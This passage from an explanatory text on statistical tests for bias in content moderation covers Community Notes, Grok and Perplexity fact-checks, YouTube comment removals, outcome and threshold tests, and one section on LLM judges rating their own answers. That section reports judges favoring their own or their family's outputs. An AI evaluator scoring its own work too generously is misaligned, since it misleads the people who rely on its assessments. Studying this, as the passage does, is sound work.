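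In the terms used earlier, the system has low sensitivity. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts that X users had asked Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to verify. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Displayed notes track accuracy as judged by Grok, but they miss most of the posts it judged false.

When sensitivity is this low, a small difference in sensitivity between groups can have a large effect. If the system caught 4% of Democrats' misleading posts and 9.2% of Republicans', equal numbers of misleading posts would produce 2.3 times as many correct notes on Republicans' posts. This could happen if Democratic raters protected their own side more than Republican raters did, because a note needs some support from raters on the poster's side.

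Survey evidence of such a difference is mixed. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed people false headlines and said that fact-checkers had found them false. Democrats still rated 25% of the pro-Democratic headlines as accurate, and Republicans 32% of the pro-Republican ones. By this measure, Republicans were slightly less willing to admit that their own side's claims were false.

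Clemm von Hohenberg, however, found that liberals gave modestly more extra credit than conservatives to news that suited their politics. Neither study tested Community Notes volunteers. A difference in how strongly each side protects its own could explain some of the 2.3-to-1 ratio, but these surveys give little reason to think it explains all of it.

### More flags or a higher rate?

The 2.3-to-1 ratio compares numbers of notes, not the share of each party's posts that are misleading, so Republicans could receive more notes because they post more. To check this, Renault and colleagues drew a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts containing the word "the", written between 2014 and 2024. Democrats wrote more of these posts than Republicans, even after Musk bought the platform, although the Republican share had grown considerably.

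This random sample rules out a simple difference in the volume of posts. However, Renault and colleagues used only one of their methods to classify the people who wrote those posts. When they used that method alone on the notes, the ratio was 1.7 rather than 2.3, so 1.7 is the fairer figure to compare with the random sample.

Most posts containing "the" are probably not political claims that anyone would check. If Republicans wrote 1.7 times as many widely read posts making factual claims, they would receive 1.7 times as many notes even if the same share of each party's claims were misleading. The published notes can't show whether this happened, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading, which leaves out posts that were checked and found accurate.

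In Renault and colleagues' results by topic, Republicans wrote 73.3% of the posts about politics that received helpful notes, 81.9% of those about health and 63.7% of those about the economy. The imbalance therefore appears in all three subjects, but these figures don't show how many claims each party made about each one. The study's comparison of success rates for proposed notes, 10.41% against 6.78%, avoids this problem, but it depends on which posts volunteers chose to annotate.

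Deleted posts can also distort the comparison. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found helpful notes on 12.9% of annotated posts by right-leaning Americans and 8.3% of those by left-leaning Americans, but they could examine only posts that still existed in March 2025. They warn that left-leaning users may delete posts more often after receiving a helpful note.

Of every 1,000 surviving left-leaning posts with proposed notes, 83 had a helpful one. For the true rate to be 12.9%, left-leaning users would have to have deleted another 53 posts with helpful notes. That is about 39% of their posts with helpful notes, assuming right-leaning users deleted none. If right-leaning users deleted some too, the left-leaning figure would have to be higher. Deletion could plausibly explain part of the gap, but explaining all of it would take a very large difference in deletion rates.

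### False, misleading or removable

Researchers also disagree about whether evidence, expert opinion or signs of manipulation should determine what counts as misinformation, according to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*. The paper uses a broad definition that covers anything demonstrably false or otherwise misleading, whatever the intention.

The choice affects what Community Notes can measure. Wack and Warren looked at notes displayed on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37.4% addressed framing, missing context, outdated information or minor details without disputing the central claim. Such a post breaks a rule against misleading content but may not break one against false statements. As with the ban on slurs, the wording of the rule can change a group's base rate.

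A balanced panel's agreement that content is false also doesn't settle what a platform should do about it. Appel and colleagues showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false headlines each, one favoring each party. Democrats wanted the platform to remove a headline 69% of the time, and Republicans 34%. Republicans were more than twice as likely to call removal censorship (65% against 29%).

Disagreement about facts explains little of this difference. Among respondents who rated the headlines as inaccurate, Democrats were still almost twice as likely as Republicans to favor removal. Appel and colleagues call this a *preference gap*, meaning the parties differ on whether platforms should remove falsehoods.

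They also found some favoritism among Democrats, who would remove 75% of the false headlines that favored Republicans but only 64% of those that favored their own party. Republicans would remove about 34% of either kind. Suppose each party posts 1,000 such falsehoods. If the rule bans whatever Democrats would remove, it is broken by 750 of the Republican posts and 640 of the Democratic ones. If it bans whatever Republicans would remove, about 340 posts from each party break it. A difference in base rates can therefore come from who defines the rule, even when both sides agree on the facts and post the same number of falsehoods.

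This limits how far the findings about sharing can justify enforcement. Someone can accept that Trump supporters shared more low-quality news and still object to suspending people for it. That objection is compatible with Mosleh and colleagues' conclusion that a politically neutral policy may produce unequal sanctions, since the conclusion is not about which policy a platform should have.

### Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity

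AI fact-checkers provide another test, because at least one has more credibility on the right. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analyzed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

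Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to request checks of Republicans' posts, and both AI models rated Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often. In a thread about the study, Rand wrote that Republicans were about twice as likely to be the target of a request. The Grok result counts especially against the claim that the earlier findings merely reflected liberal fact-checkers, because Grok is part of Musk's platform and Musk has accused fact-checkers of bias against Republicans.

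However, the two models often disagreed about particular posts. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true and the other called it false. If two models gave verdicts at random in the proportions Grok did in Wack and Warren's later data (40% true, 38% false, 20% mixed and 2% declined), they would agree about 34% of the time and contradict each other outright about 30% of the time. By that standard, Grok and Perplexity agreed considerably more often than chance would predict, but not often enough to treat either one's verdicts as the truth.

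Agreement is higher when the verdicts are clear. Wack and Warren took a sample of requests from early 2026 and asked a Perplexity model whether each post's central claim was accurate. Among the posts it could classify, its answers matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of Grok's "false" verdicts. Much of the disagreement in the larger study may therefore concern partly true claims.

Human fact-checkers also disagree with one another. On 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, while Grok's replies on X matched their ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched them 57.7% of the time. Rand reported that Grok-4 also reached 64% agreement with fact-checkers when accessed directly rather than through the bot on X. According to Wack and Warren, a September 2026 version of the study used 188 posts and found 57.9% agreement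 for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. The models may agree with fact-checkers nearly as often as fact-checkers agree with each other, but agreement among fact-checkers is low for ratings used as reference labels.

A model that often makes mistakes can still flag the less accurate party's posts more often, because error rates that are the same for both parties shrink the gap without reversing it. If 40% of Democrats' checked posts and 60% of Republicans' are inaccurate, a model that flags 70% of inaccurate posts and 30% of accurate ones will flag 46% of the Democrats' posts and 54% of the Republicans'.

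Unequal errors could produce the same result without any real difference. Suppose 40% of each party's checked posts are inaccurate, and the model catches 70% of those. If it also wrongly flags 30% of Democrats' accurate posts and 43% of Republicans', it will flag 46% of Democrats' posts and 54% of Republicans' overall. Both models could make errors that favor the same party, since AI models often share mistakes.

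The comparison with fact-checkers uses too few posts to detect a bias of this size. In the example, the model is right about 70% of Democrats' posts and 62% of Republicans', a difference of 8 points. If half of the 100 posts came from each party, the margin of error on a difference in agreement would be about 20 points. With 188 posts, it would still be about 14 points. An auditor would need roughly 600 posts from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference.

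The results for Grok and Perplexity therefore add to the evidence that Republicans' posts on X really were inaccurate more often, but they don't show how large the difference is. They also cover only posts that someone chose to question. Community Notes will not remain a source of evidence fully separate from AI judgments, because X began letting AI programs write notes in September 2025. Indicator reported that by January 2026 these programs were writing about 18% of the notes that were rated helpful.

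## Comparing groups after adjusting for content

An auditor without trusted labels can still make an *adjusted comparison* by measuring the features that would justify a flag, such as slurs or threats, and then comparing the groups' flag rates among posts with the same features. Gaebler and Goel (2025) call this a benchmark test in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* and note that researchers have used it in nearly every domain where they study discrimination.

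The simplest way to adjust is *matching*, in which the auditor pairs each of B's posts with one of A's that has the same features and averages the differences in how the evaluator treated them. *Regression* instead fits an equation that predicts flags from the features and the group. The group's coefficient is the adjusted gap. Regression can use posts without an exact match, but only by assuming that the equation has the right form.

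Exact matches become scarce as the list of features grows. A *propensity score* condenses the list into one number, the estimated probability that a post with those features comes from group B. The auditor then matches posts from A with posts from B that have similar scores. If the scores are accurate, the matched groups have the same mix of measured features on average, even when individual pairs differ.

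### The YouTube comment study

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019), in *Bias Misperceived*, used propensity scores to test whether comments were more likely to be removed under right-leaning YouTube videos. They studied 84,068 comments on 258 videos from 91 channels. The fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had rated all the videos. They classified each channel's leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans shared its website more on Twitter. They collected the comments in January 2018, checked again in June, and treated every missing comment as moderated.

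They adjusted for these variables:

- the video's views, and its likes and dislikes per view, each in four bands
- whether the channel was politically extreme
- whether fact-checkers had rated the video true, and whether the comment came before or after the fact-check
- whether the comment contained words from each of eight categories: swearing (including hate speech), laughter, emoji, accusations of fakery, government officials, American places, other countries, and personal words such as "your"

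These variables allow 131,072 combinations, more than the number of comments, so exact matching was impractical. Instead, the team matched each comment with the two comments from the other side that had the closest propensity scores.

| Comments that disappeared | Raw rates | Adjusted rates |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning and right-leaning videos | 2.35% and 4.20% | 2.51% and 2.52% |
| Center and extreme channels | 2.14% and 3.65% | 2.36% and 3.57% |
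| False and true videos | 3.42% and 1.92% | 3.32% and 1.17% |
| Before and after the fact-check | 2.73% and 4.20% | 2.87% and 3.54% |

After adjustment, the gap in removals between left and right shrank from 1.85 percentage points to 0.01 (interval −0.17 to 0.16), while the other three gaps remained. Right-leaning videos had more dislikes, more swearing in their comments and more false ratings. In the adjusted comparison, differences like these account for the extra removals.

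Nobody outside YouTube knows whether YouTube's staff or software, the person who uploaded the video, or the commenters themselves removed the comments. Jiang and colleagues simulated commenters deleting up to half of the missing comments, and still found no gap between left and right. But the simulation assumed the same rate of self-deletion everywhere, and uploaders on one side may delete critical comments more often.

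The result also held with a different word list and in a simulation where fact-checkers were slightly too harsh on conservative videos. If the fact-checkers were very harsh, so that conservative videos rated "half true" or "mostly true" should have counted as true, a bias against the right appeared. Dropping channels with scores near the political center also changed the result, toward bias against the right at some cutoffs and against the left at others. Some instability is expected, since each change of cutoff adds or removes whole channels. With only 91 channels, the interval may understate the uncertainty.

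The study sorts comments by the political leaning of the video they appear under, regardless of who wrote them. A conservative's comment under a left-leaning video goes in the left-leaning group, so the study cannot show whether YouTube treated conservative users fairly.

### Omitting a feature, or adjusting for the wrong one

An adjusted comparison can fail in two opposite ways. *Omitted-variable bias* arises when the auditor leaves out a feature that justifies flags and is more common in one group. Suppose that in scenario 1, where the evaluator is fair, 800 of each group's violations contain slurs. The remaining violations, 200 from A and 1,200 from B, are threats in ordinary words. No permitted post contains a slur, and the auditor measures only slurs.

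*Included-variable bias* arises when the auditor adjusts for a feature that is itself biased. Suppose that in scenario 2, where the evaluator wrongly flags far more of B's posts, the auditor adjusts for a toxicity score from a program that misreads B's dialect. The program gives a high score to every violation, and also to 500 of A's permitted posts and 1,444 of B's. The evaluator flags 90% of high-scoring posts and nothing else, which produces exactly the flags in scenario 2.

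| Posts compared | Group A flagged | Group B flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fair evaluator, posts with slurs | 720 of 800 (90%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Fair evaluator, posts without slurs | 630 of 9,200 (6.8%) | 1,480 of 9,200 (16.1%) |
| Biased evaluator, high toxicity score | 1,350 of 1,500 (90%) | 2,200 of 2,444 (90%) |
| Biased evaluator, low toxicity score | 0 of 8,500 | 0 of 7,556 |

The fair evaluator appears to flag B's posts more than twice as often as similar posts by A, and adjusting for slurs removes none of the original 8.5-point gap. The biased evaluator appears perfectly fair because the adjustment treats B's inflated toxicity scores as a legitimate reason for the extra flags.

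Adding variables can therefore fix the first problem while causing the second. In the power company case, for example, comparing only employees with the same education would have hidden the racial disparity in promotions that the diploma rule caused.

Some of the YouTube controls are open to this objection. Jiang and colleagues (2020) call dislikes a "justifiable" variable because heavily disliked videos attract more user reports and attention from moderators. That explains why moderators remove comments, but it does not show that the comments broke a rule. If liberals disliked and reported conservative videos in large numbers, comments on those videos would face more scrutiny, and adjusting for dislikes would hide the effect of that scrutiny on removals.

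The eight word categories raise a similar problem. The team chose them because they predicted removal, so they may include features that moderators had no good reason to respond to. If moderators wrongly removed comments that mentioned Texas, for example, adjusting for American places would hide the error. The study may also have omitted relevant features, since a list of words can't identify every threat and the team had no data on users' past behavior. These problems could bias the estimate in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the data which effect is larger.

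The adjusted result still weakens the simplest argument for bias, because it shows that the raw gap could arise without any political double standard. It does not show that YouTube's moderation was neutral. Reporting estimates with and without disputed controls, such as dislikes, would show how much the result depends on them.

### Adjusting only for risk

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a method that uses every available feature but gives each one only as much weight as its ability to predict the outcome justifies. They call it *risk-adjusted regression*. In moderation, it would work like this:

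1. Use all the features, including the author's group, to estimate each post's risk, meaning its probability of breaking the rule.
2. Compare the groups' flag rates among posts with the same estimated risk, ignoring all other features.
3. Calculate how far an unmeasured feature could change the result.

The regression in the second step is:

log-odds of a flag = group term + a function of risk

A group term of zero means that the evaluator treats equally risky posts the same way regardless of group. A term of 0.69 for group B means that the odds of a flag are twice as high for its posts as for equally risky posts from the comparison group.

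In the example of the misleading toxicity score, 1,000 of A's 1,500 high-scoring posts are violations, a risk of 67%. For B the risk is 1,000 out of 2,444, or 41%. The evaluator flags 90% of both, so it treats B's posts as harshly as posts by A that are much more likely to break the rule. Leaving the author's group out of the first step would hide this by giving all high-scoring posts the same risk. (To measure the size of the bias, the auditor would also need some posts by A with a risk near 41%.)

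The method also gives the right answer in the earlier case, where false positive rates differed only because group B had more borderline posts. The evaluator flagged all borderline posts in both groups, so a risk-adjusted comparison would find no difference.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. Adjusting for everything that officers recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to about 1.2, but adjusting only for the risk that the person was carrying a weapon raised it to about 2.

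The conventional adjustment gave a lower figure because it controlled for reasons such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but were weak predictors of whether someone had a weapon. The risk adjustment gave a higher figure than the raw one because the white people who were stopped were more likely to be armed. Their estimated rate was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people.

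A risk-adjusted gap can arise without a double standard. In a simulation where race had no direct effect on frisks, the true risk-adjusted odds ratios were 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, because the simulated officers responded to behavior that was a poor predictor of weapons. Risk adjustment detects unequal treatment at equal risk, whether the cause is prejudice or a badly designed rule.

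This analysis works only if the decision has a measurable purpose, such as finding weapons, and the auditor knows the outcome in enough cases to estimate risk. Police data show who had a weapon only among people whom officers frisked. The analysis therefore assumes that people with the same recorded features were equally likely to be armed whether or not officers frisked them. This assumption would fail if officers noticed something suspicious and did not write it down.

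The third step tests how much such unrecorded information could matter. Jung and colleagues allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had higher odds of a frisk than white pedestrians at the same risk. A revised version of the paper, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, simplifies this step by expressing the possible error as a single number, the average gap between true and estimated risk.

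A platform can avoid part of the problem by labeling a random sample that includes posts the evaluator passed. But it is harder to verify that a post violates the rules than that someone has a weapon. If labelers wrongly marked 1,000 of B's permitted posts as violations, as in the earlier example of biased labels, and all of these had high toxicity scores, the estimated risk for B's high-scoring posts would rise from 41% to 82%, and the evaluator would appear lenient toward B.

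A single adjusted figure can also hide how the gap between groups varies with risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the order reversed at high risk. Gaebler and Goel point out that few datasets are detailed enough for risk adjustment, and instead pair a simple comparison of decision rates with an outcome test.

### Language models that judge their own answers

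Researchers face the same problem when they ask whether LLM judges favor their own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that leading models did, and that models better at recognizing their own text favored it more strongly. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that LLMs preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones by humans, even after controlling for content quality. An employer's model might therefore favor applicants who had used the same model to write their résumés.

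A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a simple comparison. The study tested whether judges favor models from their own family, using 9,312 judgments of answer pairs by models from four families. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed almost no gap in favor of Yi. Across the four families, the size of this gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers.

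The team then compared how different judges rated the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points, and this preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. The comparison needs no reference labels because the judges all rate the same answers, so answer quality is held constant.

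Another approach is to use questions with known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, looked at pairs in which only one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was the wrong one in only about 4% of these pairs.

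The 86% may overstate the judge's favoritism, because a model that gets a problem wrong may also be unable to recognize the right answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra support the judge gives its own wrong answers, compared with the other model's, counts as self-preference.

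| Judge and task | Support for its own worse answers | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. The reduction varied widely between models, and the strongest models in the table kept about a third of their apparent self-preference. Some of these estimates use few cases (20 for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics). The method could also remove real favoritism if the substitute answers came from the judge's own model family, because judges tend to favor those answers too.

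These results change how to read an earlier finding about model size. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the win rate a model gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate a panel of three other LLMs gave them. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% and the panel gave it 54.5%, so the adjustment removed any sign of favoritism. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points, which suggested that small models were the most biased. But a judge that chooses at random picks its own answers half the time, however bad they are. In the data from Roytburg and colleagues, the same small model supported its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers just as often.

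For open-ended questions, human ratings can stand in for correctness. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models and fitted this equation:

judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias

If the slope is 0.8, the self-bias is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, a judge gives an answer that people score at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most scores were above 0.9, but they were about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

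Human ratings are an imperfect control. If they miss some real differences in quality, a judge that detects those differences will seem to favor itself, which is omitted-variable bias again. The equation also assumes that people and the judge share other preferences, such as for long answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge both problems, although controlling for length hardly changed their estimates.

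*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored all the models' sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen each one. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower.

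The average self-preference was 0.003 points (interval −0.05 to 0.06) after the team adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Individual judges varied considerably, so the near-zero average could combine some that favored themselves with others that did the opposite. Scores also depended on the authorship stated in the prompt. Sets averaged about 4.9 when the prompt called them the judge's own and 4.5 when it credited another model, regardless of which model had actually chosen them.

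Included-variable bias can also arise here. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave more support to text they found easier to predict, and that text from their own family was more predictable to them. Adjusting for predictability cut the estimated family preference by 61%, but adjusting for human judgments of quality did not reduce it. Predictable text is not necessarily better, and judges may favor their own family's text because it is familiar, so the 61% reduction does not mean that most of the preference was deserved.

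## Testing whether flags turn out to be correct

Adjusted comparisons can mislead when the auditor omits a relevant feature or includes a biased one. The *outcome test* avoids these errors because it uses no features. The auditor checks which flagged posts actually broke the rule, then compares precision (the share that did) between the groups.

*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) traces the idea to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1957 that biased decision makers act as if they were willing to pay for their bias. A bank that is prejudiced against Black applicants will turn away some who would have repaid, and lend only to the most reliable. Its loans to Black borrowers should therefore perform better than its loans to white borrowers. In moderation the direction reverses, because a flag is a penalty rather than a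 benefit. An evaluator that needs less evidence to flag group B will flag more of B's doubtful posts, so its flags on B will be correct less often.

In scenario 2, precision is 66.7% for A and 40.9% for B, so the test points to bias against B. The test also requires little labeling. Labels for 100 flagged posts from each group would give a margin of error of about 13 points on this 26-point difference, and unflagged posts need no labels. But in scenario 1, precision is 66.7% for A and 81.8% for B. The test would suggest that the evaluator needs less evidence to flag A, even though its error rates are the same for both groups.

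### Why average precision can mislead

The cause is infra-marginality. A double standard affects decisions about posts near the threshold, but precision is an average over all flagged posts, including those far above it.

Gaebler and Goel illustrate how the outcome test can mislead with a bank that lends to everyone who has at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, and in the other 64% do. Under the outcome test, the bank would seem to have demanded more of the first group, but it used the same 50% threshold for both. The repayment rates differ because the first group had more applicants well above that threshold.

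Searches can succeed at very different rates across groups even when one rule applies to everyone. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine police who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches of white drivers therefore succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time.

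Scenario 1 could arise in the same way. Suppose the evaluator flags every post with at least a 40% chance of breaking the rule. Of A's 1,350 flagged posts, 720 have a 90% chance and 630 have a 40% chance, which gives 648 + 252 = 900 violations. Of B's 2,200 flagged posts, 1,840 have a 90% chance and 360 have a 40% chance, which gives 1,656 + 144 = 1,800 violations. B's flags are correct more often because a larger share of its violations are blatant.

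### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate the thresholds themselves. In their *threshold test*, each stopped driver has some probability of carrying contraband, and officers search the driver if that probability exceeds a threshold, which can vary by race and police department. The researchers assume that the probabilities for each race in each department follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that is fully determined by its average and spread.

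Each combination of race and department has two known figures, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that found contraband. Each combination also has three unknowns, which are the average, the spread and the threshold. Four racial groups and 100 departments therefore give 800 figures for 1,200 unknowns. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the unknowns to 606 by assuming that each average and each spread combines one effect for race with one for department.

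They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. The estimated search thresholds were 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. When they divided the stops by day of the week instead of race, the thresholds were about the same for each day, as one would hope.

In Raleigh, the threshold test and the outcome test disagreed. Officers found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which by the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggested bias against Black drivers. It estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, but searched white drivers only when it was at least 9%. Simoiu and colleagues think the threshold test is probably right. Searches prompted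 by an officer seeing suspected contraband succeed unusually often, and they were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of white drivers.

That conclusion relies on the model. Gaebler and Goel object that the estimates are sensitive to the model's exact form and that the data alone do not determine them. An auditor who compares only A and B would also have more unknowns than figures, no matter how many online communities supplied data. With 50 communities, for example, there would be 200 figures for 202 unknowns. The auditor would therefore have to rely on assumptions about which values are plausible.

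### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler solution, the *robust outcome test*. For flags, the rule is to conclude that the evaluator has a lower threshold for a group only if it flags that group more often and those flags are correct less often.

| | Flag rate (A, B) | Precision (A, B) | Outcome test alone | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 13.5%, 22% | 66.7%, 81.8% | Bias against A | Inconclusive |
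| Scenario 2 | 13.5%, 22% | 66.7%, 40.9% | Bias against B | Bias against B |
| Scenario 3 | 13.5%, 13.5% | 66.7%, 70.4% | Slight bias against A | Inconclusive |

The result for scenario 2 is guaranteed only under an assumption called the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. If all posts are sorted by their probability of breaking the rule, given what the evaluator can see, B's share of the posts must either keep rising or keep falling as that probability rises. For example, the assumption holds if B wrote 40% of the safest posts, 50% of the doubtful ones and 60% of the worst, but fails if those shares are 40%, 60% and 40%.

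Under this assumption, one group is riskier throughout. At any shared threshold, the riskier group's flag rate and precision are both at least as high as the other group's. B therefore cannot have a higher flag rate but lower precision than the other group if both share a threshold.

A higher threshold for B cannot give B both a higher flag rate and lower precision than A either, because raising B's threshold lowers its flag rate and raises its precision. If B is the riskier group, its precision is already at least as high as A's when both have the same threshold, so raising B's threshold cannot bring it below A's. If A is the riskier group, B's flag rate is already no higher than A's at the same threshold, so raising B's threshold cannot bring it above A's. The only remaining explanation is a lower threshold for B.

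Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. They looked for agencies that searched a minority group more often than white people but found contraband in a smaller share of those searches. The test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the others. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than they searched Black people. Neither result covers whom officers chose to stop.

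The California records lacked the detail needed to check the assumption. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on loans, bail, police frisks and law school admissions. When they simulated decisions with those data, the robust test's conclusive results were almost always in the right direction.

The assumption is most likely to fail when one group is harder to judge. Gaebler and Goel's *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* gives an example in which a bank again lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The robust test would wrongly indicate that the second group faced a higher threshold, when the rates differ because the bank could more easily tell good applicants from bad ones in that group.

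An AI model that is less accurate on one group's dialect could create the same problem. Suppose the evaluator in scenario 2 flags any post with at least a 40% chance of being a violation but can rarely classify B's posts with confidence. Of B's 2,200 flagged posts, 40 have a 90% chance of being violations and 2,160 have a 40% chance, which gives 36 + 864 = 900 violations. The robust test would wrongly indicate a double standard. B's members would still receive more wrong flags, but the remedy would be to make the model more accurate on their posts rather than to raise the threshold for flagging them.

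Large differences in base rates make the test less likely to detect real bias. Suppose the evaluator in scenario 1 keeps its 40% threshold for A but begins to flag another 400 of B's posts, each with a 30% chance of being a violation. It now flags 2,600 of B's posts, of which 1,920 are violations. Precision for B falls from 82% to 74%, which is still above A's 67%, so the test remains inconclusive despite the double standard. B's wrongly flagged posts would have to rise from 400 to more than 900 before the test pointed to bias. In Gaebler and Goel's simulations, the test was often inconclusive on the law school data, which had especially large gaps in base rates.

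### Sampling posts near the threshold

A *marginal outcome test* avoids infra-marginality by comparing only the cases that the decision maker nearly decided the other way. These cases are hard to identify when the decision makers are human, so researchers who study bail often rely on courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random. If a strict judge would detain a defendant whom a lenient judge would release, the case is probably near the threshold.

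This is much easier when the AI evaluator gives each post a score, because the auditor can sample posts that scored just above the threshold. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) describes this approach for LinkedIn, using a narrow band of scores because too few cases fall exactly on the threshold. The band includes only scores at or above the threshold, since LinkedIn usually has no outcomes for cases below it. A moderation auditor could have people label posts on both sides of the threshold.

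The method can distinguish the two explanations for scenario 2. In the double-standard version below, the evaluator flags any post from B that has at least a 15% chance of being a violation.

| | Group A | Group B, scenario 1 | Group B, scenario 2, double standard | Group B, scenario 2, weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts with a 90% chance of violation | 720 | 1,840 | 760 | 40 |
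| Flagged posts at the threshold | 630 | 360 | 1,440 | 2,160 |
| Precision at the threshold | 40% | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| Overall precision | 66.7% | 81.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% |

Only the double standard produces a difference at the threshold. With about 400 labeled posts near the threshold from each group, the margin of error on that difference would be at most about 7 percentage points.

This can happen even if nobody programmed separate thresholds. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) explains that one score threshold can amount to different effective thresholds if the scores are miscalibrated. For example, an evaluator might flag every post that scores at least 0.4, but B's posts that score exactly 0.4 might break the rule only 15% of the time. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, shows that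 for an algorithm with a score threshold, the marginal outcome test is the same as checking calibration at that threshold.

Some systems have no visible threshold. An LLM may return only a verdict, and *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (2023) notes that ranking systems have no fixed decision threshold.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a difference between groups at the margin. Canay and colleagues show that even perfectly measured marginal outcomes can mislead if the decision maker also considers something other than the measured outcome. Suppose an evaluator flags possible threats at a 20% chance of violation and possible insults at 60%, for both groups, because threats do more harm. If group A has 100 threats and 300 insults at these thresholds and group B has 300 threats and 100 insults, precision at the margin will be 50% for A and 30% for B. Canay and colleagues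 prove that such factors can invalidate the test even when they are unrelated to group membership overall. In this example, an auditor who knew the policy could compare the groups separately for threats and for insults.

Hull defends the test by defining bias more broadly. In Hull's account, a difference at the margin shows that the decision maker is not ranking cases by an accurate prediction of the official outcome. The reason could be prejudice, mistaken beliefs or another goal. The evaluator of threats and insults would fail by this definition too, since it does not rank posts only by their chance of breaking the rule. Both accounts agree that a difference at the margin does not by itself reveal a preference against a group.

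### Peer review at a machine-learning conference

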